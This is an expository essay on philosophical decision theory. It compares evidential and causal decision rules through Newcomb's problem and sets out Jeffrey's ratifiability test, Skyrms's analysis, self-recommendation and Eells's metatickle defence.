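# Ratifiability and self-recommendation as tests of decision rules

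## How do decision rules differ, and how can they be tested?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its acts will lead to. Its central objects are decision rules, which take a description of a choice and the agent's beliefs and values, and return the acts that the agent may rationally perform. Philosophers also call a single rule a "decision theory", as in "causal decision theory". They have proposed many rules that disagree with one another, sometimes about very simple cases.

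One way to judge between decision rules is to use each rule to evaluate its own advice or its own adoption. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the test of ratifiability, which an act passes if it still looks best to an agent who has decided on it. Brian Skyrms raised the question of self-recommendation in 1982. A rule passes this test if it would permit its own adoption when an agent used it to choose among rules. Both tests were introduced during a dispute about the place of causation in rational choice, and they are hard to follow without some knowledge of that dispute.

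### Expected utility

Suppose a student must decide whether to study for an exam. She has two acts to choose from, and the world may turn out to be in one of two states: she passes or she fails. Each pairing of an act with a state is an outcome. A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome, and a credence is her degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives her these figures:

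| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| She does not study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the credences. For studying, it is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1. For not studying, it is (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study.

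Not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it is better in every state (by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails), but this does not settle the choice, because studying changes how likely she is to pass. This is a case of act-state dependence, in which the choice of an act changes the probability of the states that fix its outcome. Comparing acts column by column is not safe in such cases.

### Evidence and causes

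The rules agree up to this point, but they can diverge because an act can change the probability of a state either by influencing it or merely by being evidence about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the second toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second. Similarly, a symptomatic act is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. The rules disagree about whether an agent should give that evidence any weight when she chooses.

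Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives it full weight. For an act A and states S₁ to Sₙ,

Evidential EU(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) × U(A & Sₙ)

Here U is utility, and Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in the state given that she performs the act, which is Cr(S & A) divided by Cr(A). This is the sum the student did above. It has no term for causation. If doing A would be a sign of S, S gets more weight in evaluating A.

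Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the weights the same for every act and moves the dependence into the states. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the states are dependency hypotheses: complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. If these are K₁ to Kₙ,

Causal EU(A) = Cr(K₁) × U(A & K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ) × U(A & Kₙ)

The credences here are unconditional. In the exam example, suppose the student thinks it 20% likely that she would pass whatever she did, 70% likely that she would pass only if she studied, and 10% likely that she would fail whatever she did. Studying then gets (0.2 × 1) + (0.7 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and not studying gets (0.2 × 5) + (0.7 × −2) + (0.1 × −2) = −0.6. These are the same numbers as before because, in this example, studying is evidence of a pass only through its power to cause one.

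Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, treats EDT and CDT as one formula that differs in a single term, the probability of a possibility relative to an act. EDT uses ordinary conditional credence for this term, and CDT uses a causal kind of supposition. Causal theorists have defined the causal version in several ways. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) used credences in statements of the form "if I were to do A, S would come about". Their version and Lewis's agree on Newcomb's problem, the case that made the dispute famous.

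### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this. She wants only money, values each additional dollar equally, and believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

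| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under the evidential formula, the weights differ between the rows. If she takes one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000. If she takes both, that credence is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one box, and it still does so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. Many readers had worked out this break-even point, Gardner reports in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column in which Nozick answers readers' letters.

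The causal formula uses two dependency hypotheses, that the million is there whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does. If p is her credence in the first, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (p × $1,001,000) + ((1 − p) × $1,000), which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any value of p, so the formula recommends it however confident she is that the million is there.

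This predictor is unrealistic, but the same structure can arise without one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose a suspect is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will do whatever she does. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, EDT then favours silence, because her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses. CDT favours confession, because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. More generally, Huttegger writes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the two rules are incompatible whenever an agent's causal and evidential beliefs differ.

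### Why intuitions end in stalemate

Choosing the decision rule that gives the right answer to Newcomb's problem has not worked, because people disagree about which answer is right. Nozick wrote in 1969, as quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, yet people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with many on each side thinking the other side silly. Of the first 148 letters that tried to solve the puzzle for Gardner's column, 89 were for one box and 37 for both, while the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Because magazine readers and philosophers are different populations, these figures don't show whether opinion has changed, but they do show that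 neither answer is obvious enough to use as a standard for judging decision rules.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Two-boxers can reply with a story from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay the chooser more. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The chooser knows this advice in advance, so she may as well follow it, even if she has no such friend.

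Another approach is to find a parallel case with a clear answer. Nozick described a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces an inclination toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. The son's choice cannot change who his father was, and Nozick thought the chooser in Newcomb's problem is in the same position. One-boxers had parallels too. A reader named Robert Heppe wrote that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a game in which the human moves first and openly, and in that game anyone would leave the thousand dollars.

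Nozick saw that neither parallel could settle the question, because whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to answer them differently. Someone who offers a parallel therefore has to explain why the hard case is harder without thereby giving a reason for the verdicts to differ. He applied this demanding requirement to both sides.

*How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more radical complaint. It argues that the feeling that one ought to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem amounts to a claim that there are decisive reasons for taking both, and is not itself a further reason. On this view, two people who only tell each other their verdicts about the problem have not yet given each other any reasons to consider.

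Appealing to general principles instead of particular cases doesn't help much. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, observes that people differ in how compelling they find a principle relative to a case, and that one person may find both compelling and be unable to say which is more so. Newcomb's problem is especially awkward because both sides start from a principle that seems safe: never take a dominated act, or always maximize expected utility given the evidence.

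### Turning a rule on itself

Decision rules are supposed to help agents get what they want, so we might be able to test them by their results when intuition can't decide between them. Pettigrew explains why this is difficult, using a rule called Maximin, which picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an agent chooses first between a sure 1 unit of utility and a bet that gives 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, and then between another sure 1 and a bet that gives 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Maximin picks the sure unit both times, for a total of 2, although taking both bets would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

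This loss comes from only one pair of choices, and Maximin might do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. To find out, one would have to weigh its performance across situations without knowing which of them the agent will meet. Weighing uncertain prospects is what a decision rule is for, so the comparison itself requires one. If the critic uses a different rule, a defender of Maximin has no reason to accept the result.

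Pettigrew's solution is to test a decision rule by using it to choose among decision rules. He calls a rule self-recommending if it permits choosing itself, and self-undermining if it does not. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) borrows a comparison from Lewis to show what is wrong with self-undermining rules. If a consumer magazine rated a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable, its readers could not fully trust it. The method is attractive because it needs no neutral ground. In his lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), Pettigrew calls the result an "internal critique", one made from a standpoint that the criticized theory has to accept. The test can rule out some rules, but passing it does not show that a rule is good, since a rule that permits every act will recommend itself.

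Ratifiability and self-recommendation both test a rule by its own standards, but ratifiability applies to a single act after the decision, while self-recommendation applies to a whole rule before the decisions it will govern. To test an act for ratifiability, the agent supposes that she has settled on it, adds that news to her beliefs, and checks whether the act still has the highest expected utility among her options. To test a rule for self-recommendation, she compares rules by what each would get her across the problems she might face, since she may not know yet which ones she will face, and checks whether the rule she is using is among the best.

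Ratifiability and self-recommendation can give different verdicts in the same case. A follower of CDT who has decided to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty and still prefers taking both, by $1,000, so her act is ratifiable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that CDT may also endorse preparing for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, since that disposition will prompt a prediction of one-boxing.

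The tests also differ in when a rule can fail them. If an agent's decision gives her no new evidence about the world, learning of it changes none of her credences, so an act that maximized expected utility before the decision still does so afterwards and is ratifiable. A rule can fail to recommend itself even in these cases, as Pettigrew and colleagues show for rules that allow for risk aversion. When choices are evidence about the states, as in Newcomb's problem, Pettigrew raises a different worry, that every available rule may be self-undermining.

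## What is a ratifiable act?

Richard Jeffrey introduced the evidential formula in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. By the second edition, in 1983, Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the formula sometimes recommends bad choices. He thought one should take both boxes, but he did not want to adopt the causal formula to get that answer. James Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* that Jeffrey saw the absence of causal notions as one of his theory's main virtues.

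Jeffrey therefore kept his formula and added a condition on the acts it may recommend. Before she decides, the chooser in Newcomb's problem treats her choice as news about what the predictor did. Once she has decided, she already has that news, and she may learn nothing more by reaching for the boxes. Jeffrey proposed comparing the acts from this later standpoint. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his maxim as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." The idea owed much to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who used a related thought to defend the evidential formula without amending it.

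### Deciding on an act and performing it

Jeffrey's definition treats deciding on an act and performing it as two events. A person nearly always performs the act he has decided on, but something can prevent it. A prisoner who has decided to confess might have a stroke before he can speak, and one who has decided to stay silent might talk because someone has secretly given him a truth drug. Changing one's mind does not count as failing to carry out a decision, because the definition refers to a final decision.

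To test an act A, the chooser does the following:

1. She supposes that she has finally decided on A, and adjusts her credences to fit.
2. Using those credences, she works out the evidential expected utility of performing A.
3. Using the same credences, she works out the evidential expected utility of performing each alternative, as if she might still do it despite her decision.
4. If no alternative comes out higher than A, then A is ratifiable.

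She then starts again with the next act, supposing a decision for that one instead.

In symbols, let dA be the proposition that she decides on A. The value of performing B after deciding on A is

Evidential EU(B | dA) = Cr(S₁ | B & dA) × U(B & S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | B & dA) × U(B & Sₙ)

and A is ratifiable if Evidential EU(A | dA) is at least as great as Evidential EU(B | dA) for every alternative B. (The formula assumes that she cares about what she does and what results, and attaches no further value to the decision itself.) As Joyce describes it, choosing then has two stages. The agent strikes out every act that is not ratifiable, and from those that remain she picks one with the highest expected utility.

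### The test in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the chooser has decided to take one box, and so is 99% confident that the million is there. If she takes one box, she can expect $990,000, as in the evidential calculation. If she takes both despite her decision, she can expect (0.99 × $1,001,000) + (0.01 × $1,000) = $991,000. Taking both looks better, so one-boxing is not ratifiable.

Now suppose she has decided to take both boxes. Her credence that the million is there is then 0.01, which makes one box worth $10,000 and both boxes worth $11,000. Two-boxing still looks best after she has decided on it, so it is ratifiable.

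| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| She has decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The unamended evidential formula compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, so one-boxing gets credit for the good news it brings. Jeffrey's test compares figures within a row, where the credences are the same for both acts and the only difference is the extra thousand dollars.

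This calculation relies on an assumption. In the top row, the chooser stays 99% confident of the million even on the supposition that she takes both boxes after deciding on one. That is reasonable if the predictor's forecast was, in effect, a forecast of her decision, and if whatever could make her hand go astray has nothing to do with the forecast. Her decision then *screens off* her performance from the prediction, which means that once she takes the decision into account, the performance is no further evidence about what was predicted:

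Cr(million | takes both & decided on one) = Cr(million | takes one & decided on one)

The same must hold given a decision for both. These conditions concern only credences, so Jeffrey could assume them without mentioning causes. But he needed them to hold in the cases that had troubled him.

### Van Fraassen's case

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which it is false, which Jeffrey reported in the second edition as a variant of his own Prisoner's Dilemma. In Jeffrey's version, each prisoner serves four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner is nearly certain that he will do what he decides, and that the other will do the same as he does.

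Jeffrey first assumed that, once a prisoner has made a decision, whether he carries it out gives him no further evidence about what his partner will do. A prisoner who has decided to confess then expects his partner to confess, whatever he himself does. He expects about four years in prison if he confesses and about ten if he stays silent, so confessing is ratifiable. If he has decided to stay silent, he expects his partner to stay silent too, and confessing would set him free. Silence is therefore not ratifiable, which is the result Jeffrey wanted.

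Van Fraassen's variant changes what the prisoner believes about slips. Whatever might stop him from confessing after he has decided to confess would probably be at work on his partner too, with the same result. If he finds himself silent despite his decision, that is now a sign that his partner is silent as well. The approximate sentences he expects are these:

| | Performance tells him nothing more | Slips affect both prisoners alike |
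|---|---|---|
| Decides to confess, and confesses | 4 years | 4 years |
| Decides to confess, but stays silent | 10 years | 1 year |
| Decides on silence, but confesses | 0 years | 4 years |
| Decides on silence, and stays silent | 1 year | 1 year |

In the right-hand column, silence is better after either decision, so only silence is ratifiable, although neither prisoner has gained any influence over the other.

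Jeffrey remained sure that the prisoners should confess, so he gave up ratifiability as a general solution. He had defended the idea in a 1981 article, but in the second edition he claimed only that it gives the right answers in many of the troublesome cases, adding "alas! not all". Sobel suspects that Jeffrey inserted this aside at the last minute.

Jeffrey called the variant the more plausible version, but Sobel doubts that. The influences have to stop a man from carrying out his final decision without changing his mind. A stroke can do that, but nobody expects two prisoners in separate cells to both have strokes. Still, Sobel thinks the case only needs to be possible, since a correct rule should give the right answer in every possible case. I find this hard to dispute when the rule's failure has such a clear source. The test relies on the prisoner's beliefs about slips, which have no bearing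 on whether he would be better off confessing.

In Sobel's own counterexample, a woman at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. She also believes that she will go for popcorn if and only if this signal works on her. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying would be bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there is none.

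Since she is nearly sure there is no popcorn, she should stay in her seat. But suppose she decided to stay and then found herself walking to the lobby anyway. The most likely explanation would be that the signal had influenced her, which would mean there was popcorn. Given a decision to stay, then, going looks better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is ratifiable, because a decision to go would make her nearly sure of finding popcorn.

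Jeffrey's rule would still fail here if we stipulated that her decision screens off her performance. Both acts would then be ratifiable, and the second stage would choose between them using the evidential formula, which favours going because going is such good news. In Newcomb's problem, one act is better in every state, so it comes out best under any credences that stay the same for both acts. In this case, neither going nor staying is better in every state. Sobel thinks philosophers would never have proposed ratifiability as a solution if they had looked at cases like this earlier.

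Jeffrey later changed his approach. In a note to a later chapter in *Decision*, he wrote that ratifiability had "proved to break down in certain cases", and he argued in the chapter that Newcomb problems are not real decision problems. In an ordinary decision, an agent's credence in a result given each act stays fixed while she makes up her mind, and only her credences in the acts change. The usual descriptions of Newcomb's problem give too much information for those credences to change. Suppose 99% of two-boxers find the opaque box empty, 1% of one-boxers do, and 99% of the people who find it empty are two-boxers. These figures imply that exactly half of all choosers take both boxes, so a chooser who applies them to herself already has a fixed credence in her own choice. Joyce rejects this argument and still regards Newcomb problems as trouble for Jeffrey's theory.

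### Skyrms's analysis

Since the trouble in van Fraassen's case comes from slips, one might try ruling them out. Suppose the chooser in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will do whatever she decides. Given a decision for one box, her credence that she takes both is then zero. To value taking both, the evidential formula needs her credence in the million given that she takes both, and this is one credence divided by another:

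Cr(million & takes both) ÷ Cr(takes both) = 0 ÷ 0

The result is undefined, so there is nothing to compare with the $990,000. Skyrms (1990) raises this difficulty in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. When the chosen act reaches probability 1, it still has an evidential expected utility, but its rivals have none.

Allowing a small chance of a slip makes the division possible again, but the answer then depends on what the chooser believes about slips. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she will take both boxes after deciding to take one. If the predictor forecasts only decisions, taking both by mistake is worth $991,000, as before. If the predictor forecasts what she will actually do, slips included, taking both is worth only $11,000, and one-boxing becomes ratifiable.

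Skyrms considers another repair, which uses the limits of the acts' evidential values as the agent's credence in one of the acts approaches 1. If these limits always matched the causal values at the moment of action, Jeffrey could still do without causal notions. Skyrms proves that they do not always match, using an example in which a demon tries to predict the agent's act. If he predicts correctly, she gets 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2; otherwise she gets nothing. At the start she has credence 0.9 that she will do Act 1 and the demon has predicted it, credence 0.1 that she will do Act 2 and he has predicted that, and credence zero that his prediction is wrong.

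She cannot coherently raise her zero credence in a wrong prediction while she deliberates. If she did, someone could get a bet on a wrong prediction from her for nothing beforehand and sell it back to her afterward at a positive price, so she would lose money whatever happened. Her evidential values therefore stay at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 throughout her deliberation. If she settles on Act 1, she becomes certain that the demon predicted Act 1, so the causal value of switching to Act 2 is zero, even though its evidential value is still 2. Skyrms allows that a defender of the approach might reply that a rational agent should never have started with such credences.

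### The causal version

The definition that Skyrms adopts avoids undefined credences by using the causal formula for the comparison. The chooser supposes that she does A and adjusts her credences in the states. She then holds those credences fixed and asks what each act would bring in each state. Where K₁ to Kₙ are states that her acts do not influence,

Causal EU(B | A) = Cr(K₁ | A) × U(B & K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ | A) × U(B & Kₙ)

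An act A is ratifiable in this sense if Causal EU(A | A) is at least as great as Causal EU(B | A) for every alternative B.

In Jeffrey's version B appears inside the credences, so the chooser has to ask what doing B after deciding on A would be a sign of. Here B appears only in the utilities. Newcomb's problem gives the same four dollar figures as before, without any assumption about slips. In van Fraassen's case, a prisoner who supposes that he confesses becomes nearly sure that his partner confesses too, and with that belief held fixed, silence would get him ten years instead of four. Confessing is ratifiable again, and silence is not. In the cinema case both acts are ratifiable, but the chooser can then use the ordinary causal formula to decide between them. It ranks staying higher because there is almost certainly no popcorn.

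To apply this definition, the chooser must first identify states she cannot influence, which requires the causal judgment Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Skyrms points out that once she has done so, she can find the right act more simply by maximizing causal expected utility, without using ratifiability. He concludes that the idea is important mainly for understanding deliberation, self-knowledge and the theory of games, rather than for repairing Jeffrey's theory.

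He does show that aiming for a ratifiable act is safe in one respect. If an agent chooses such an act and updates on having chosen it, the act has the highest causal expected utility when she performs it. In the simplest model of deliberation, this follows from the definition of ratifiability. Skyrms extends the result to agents whose view of what each act indicates changes as they deliberate, provided that the view changes continuously and the act stays ratifiable for some period leading up to the end of deliberation. If a rival act were better at the final moment, then by continuity it would also have been better just before, and the chosen act would not have been ratifiable then.

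He also shows that an agent must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act if she knows both that she will maximize causal expected utility once her information is in and which act she would choose given each thing she might learn. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so she gives one-boxing a credence of zero from the start. The evidential value of one-boxing is then undefined, so the two formulas cannot conflict.

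Causal theorists have stated the condition in slightly different terms. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, asks whether any alternative has a higher causal utility, assuming that the agent chooses A, and notes that Jeffrey had spelled out the idea differently. Joyce (2009) uses the utilities the agent expects to assign once she has irrevocably decided on A. Skyrms reports that Wlodzimierz Rabinowicz calls the same property "stability".

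A causal theorist, whose formula already recommends two boxes, might still want such a condition because the formula can favour an act that looks worse than the alternative once the chooser has decided on it. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes a choice between a white box and a black box, both filled by a reliable predictor. The chooser initially thinks the white box has a 50% chance of holding $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of holding $1. Its expected payoff is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain, so the ordinary causal formula favours it. But choosing the white box would be strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this choice and put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. Once she has decided on the white box, the black box looks better by $999, so the white box is not ratifiable.

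## Does self-knowledge make causal decision theory unnecessary?

Jeffrey responded to Newcomb's problem by adding a condition to the evidential formula. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells argued that the formula needs no change if the person using it knows her own beliefs and desires. He argued that it then agrees with CDT, both in the supposed counterexamples and in general. If he was right, a second formula that mentions causes is unnecessary.

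### The metatickle

Eells's defence takes its name from a simpler idea, which Huttegger explains with a tickle. Suppose the chooser in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. The tickle screens off the choice from the million, so EDT favours taking both boxes.

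Few people can count on such a tickle. Eells's proposal was that a rational agent always has a substitute for it in her own beliefs and desires. A "metatickle" is a proposition that describes them. His argument runs as follows:

1. When an act is a symptom of a state that it does not cause, some common cause lies behind both. In Newcomb's problem, this is whatever it is about the chooser that lets the predictor forecast her choice.
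2. A common cause can lead a rational person to the act only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which the act looks best.
3. The agent believes this about herself.
4. She also knows what her beliefs and desires are. Let R be the proposition that describes them.
5. Given R, her act is therefore no further evidence about the common cause, or about the state S that it produces: Cr(S | A & R) = Cr(S | R), whichever act A is.
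6. The evidential formula now gives each state the same weight for every act, as the causal formula does, so the two formulas rank the acts alike.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A gene that made people's hands reach for cigarettes against their will would be a counterexample to that step, but Eells could reply that such reaching is not a rational choice.

### A gene for smoking

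In a hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a lung disease and a wish to smoke. Half the population carries the gene, and every carrier gets the disease. Eight in ten carriers have a strong wish to smoke, compared with two in ten non-carriers. Nine in ten people with the wish smoke, and one in ten people without it do, whether or not they carry the gene.

In a population of 1,000, these figures give 500 smokers, of whom 370 carry the gene, and 500 non-smokers, of whom 130 carry it. Smoking therefore looks like bad news. But among the 500 people who have the wish, 80% carry the gene whether or not they smoke (360 of the 450 smokers and 40 of the 50 non-smokers).

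Now take an agent who has the wish. She values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and the disease at −10.

| | Credence in the gene if she smokes | Credence in the gene if she refrains | Evidential value of smoking | Evidential value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she treats her wish as evidence | 0.74 | 0.26 | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| After she treats her wish as evidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | −7 | −8 |

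In the first row, she counts the pleasure as a reason to smoke but has not yet noticed that wanting it is a sign of the gene. Once she notices, she has that evidence whether or not she smokes, so refraining would only deprive her of the pleasure. EDT now agrees with CDT, which favoured smoking all along because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene.

### Deliberating in rounds

In this example, the agent's wish stays the same while she thinks about it, but her beliefs change. Taking the wish into account raises her overall credence in the gene from 0.5 to 0.8, so a description of her beliefs becomes outdated as soon as she uses it. Huttegger asks whether the beliefs and desires in the metatickle are the ones she starts with or ones she acquires while deliberating, and finds no clear answer in Eells's basic argument. Jeffrey had said in 1981 that people act on the credences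 and utilities they have at the end of deliberation, but he didn't explain how they arrive at them.

Eells supplied one in 1984. As Sobel summarizes it, the agent works out the evidential value of each act and leans towards the better one. She then treats this leaning as evidence about herself, recalculates, and adjusts her leaning again. She repeats this until her credences, values and leaning all stop changing. Eells held that by then she would see no evidential link between her acts and any state that she believes they do not influence.

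He was answering Skyrms, who had argued in 1982 that such a process can stall. Let D be the amount by which the chooser's credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds her credence in it given two-boxing. The evidential value of one box then exceeds that of two by

D × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so one-boxing is ahead whenever D is more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the agent grows more confident of choosing whichever act is currently ahead. To represent Eells's idea, he also assumed that D shrinks smoothly to zero as she approaches certainty about her choice.

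An undecided chooser starts with a large D, so she leans towards one box. D falls as she grows surer, and the two acts tie shortly before she reaches certainty. If she grew any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would move back towards the tie. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 0.98 when she is evenly undecided and shrinks in proportion to the product of her credences in the two acts. She then stops at about 99.97% confidence that she will take one box, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", in Skyrms's words. Only a chooser who is already almost certain of two-boxing ends up certain of it. Since a tie arguably permits either act, EDT still permits one-boxing, which CDT forbids.

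In reply, Eells dropped the assumption that the agent always moves towards the act that is ahead, and added a sense of urgency. As the time to act approaches, she avoids indecision, and he argued that this leads her to take both boxes. Huttegger objects that an agent's tendency to hurry or dawdle does not show up in her preferences about outcomes. In his view, Eells built a new theory of deliberation instead of defending the old one. He also doubts that urgency would favour taking both boxes. That doubt seems justified for the chooser in the example, since the quickest way for her to end her indecision is to take the one box she is almost sure she will take.

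Huttegger's own repair keeps Skyrms's first assumption and changes the second. In his model, D keeps shrinking as long as the agent is learning about her own attitudes, even if the acts are temporarily tied. A chooser may lean towards one box at first, but once D drops below 0.001 she comes to favour two-boxing, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. He asks why a rational agent would stop deliberating at a tie while her acts were still evidence about the box. The model gives Eells the result he wanted in Newcomb's problem, provided that deliberation uncovers all or nearly all the evidence. Huttegger concedes that it may not. If the chooser believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out herself, her choice may remain evidence about the box to the end of her deliberation.

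### When the formulas agree too late

Sobel uses his cinema example against Eells as well as Jeffrey. Removing the evidential link settles Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better in every state, but not a case where the best act depends on what the agent has come to believe.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose going to the lobby is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −3 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. The woman initially has a credence of about 0.05 that there is popcorn and about 0.05 that she will go. Because of the hidden signal, her credence in popcorn is 0.9 given that she goes and 0.005 given that she stays.

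The causal formula gives going a value of about −9 and staying about −0.15, so a woman who deliberates with it leans towards staying. This makes her more confident that there is no popcorn, and she stays. The evidential formula gives going a value of 8 and staying just under 0, so a woman who uses it leans towards going. By the time she is 95% confident that she will go, her credence in popcorn has risen to about 0.86. At that point the causal formula would also favour going, with a value of about 7 against −2.6 for staying.

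Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that deliberation would completely remove the evidential link. Each woman would then find at the end that her act is the right one by both formulas. Yet the women began with the same beliefs and desires and have done different things. So it still matters which formula an agent deliberates with, even if the two formulas agree at the end of deliberation.

Eells denied that this was a genuine counterexample. He could answer that the woman who goes has misread her leaning. It came from a calculation that she would have made whether or not the signal flashed, so she should not treat it as a sign of popcorn. But Sobel mentions that the same credences could also fit a different story, in which the manager reliably predicts what his customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. If the manager can foresee her calculation, her leaning is evidence of popcorn.

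In the manager's cinema it is harder to share Sobel's certainty that she ought to stay, since each woman ends up with good evidence for the belief she acts on. But the two formulas still lead to different acts, so one cannot simply replace the other. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, maintained the objection and added that ideal followers of the two rules would also hope for different things in some problems about other people's acts, and in some where nobody acts. This counts against Eells if a theory of rational choice ought to fit with a theory of what it is rational to want to be true.

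### Imperfect self-knowledge

All these agents know their own beliefs and desires. Lewis accepted that if full rationality includes such knowledge, a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, but he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are not fully rational. Such a person may be moved partly by things other than her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts.

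In the gene case, a little doubt makes the rules disagree again. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that she has the strong wish to smoke, and keep the pleasure at 1. Smoking would be evidence that she has the wish, and refraining would be evidence that she lacks it, so her credence in the gene is 0.80 if she smokes and 0.61 if she refrains. EDT recommends refraining, which has an expected value of about −6.1, compared with −7.0 for smoking. On these figures, she has to be almost 98% sure of her wish before EDT recommends smoking.

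Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, accepts that an agent can learn a great deal about herself and should use what she learns, but he denies that rationality requires all the self-knowledge Eells's argument needs. He also doubts that a rational agent must believe that her choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation. His example is an agent who thinks that space aliens interfere with 1% of her choices, at random and without her noticing. She makes the other 99% on her own and is fully rational in making them, but because she cannot tell which choices these are, she never satisfies Eells's premise. It would be odd to conclude that decision theory offers her no guidance.

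Eells can answer that every theory of rational choice idealizes. Huttegger gives Lewis this reply, noting that CDT requires the agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which she may also be unable to do. He proposes comparing the best version of each theory and considering the limits of actual people later. That is a fair way to compare two ideals, but it offers little help to a smoker who knows she is unsure of her own desires and has to decide anyway. She can use CDT without first determining how strong her desire is.

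Sobel reports that Eells himself thought it desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents, and suggested that this was part of Jeffrey's reason for turning to ratifiability. Jeffrey's agent only has to suppose that she has decided on an act, and the supposed decision does the screening off, whereas Eells's agent actually has to find out what she believes and wants.

### Slips between decision and act

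Neither approach works in van Fraassen's variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to stop his partner too. According to Armendt, a prisoner who knows everything about his beliefs, desires and deliberation may be able to screen off his decision from his partner's. But this self-knowledge cannot screen off his failure to carry out the decision from his partner's failure, because he does not think his failure comes from his beliefs, desires or deliberation.

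Eells's argument therefore needs another premise, which Armendt calls "symmetric fallibility". For any state S, the agent must believe that a slip into the act is as likely as a slip out of it:

Cr(does A & decides against A & R & S) = Cr(does not do A & decides on A & R & S)

The same must hold when S is false. In the gene case, this means a carrier is as likely to decide against smoking and then smoke as to decide to smoke and then refrain.

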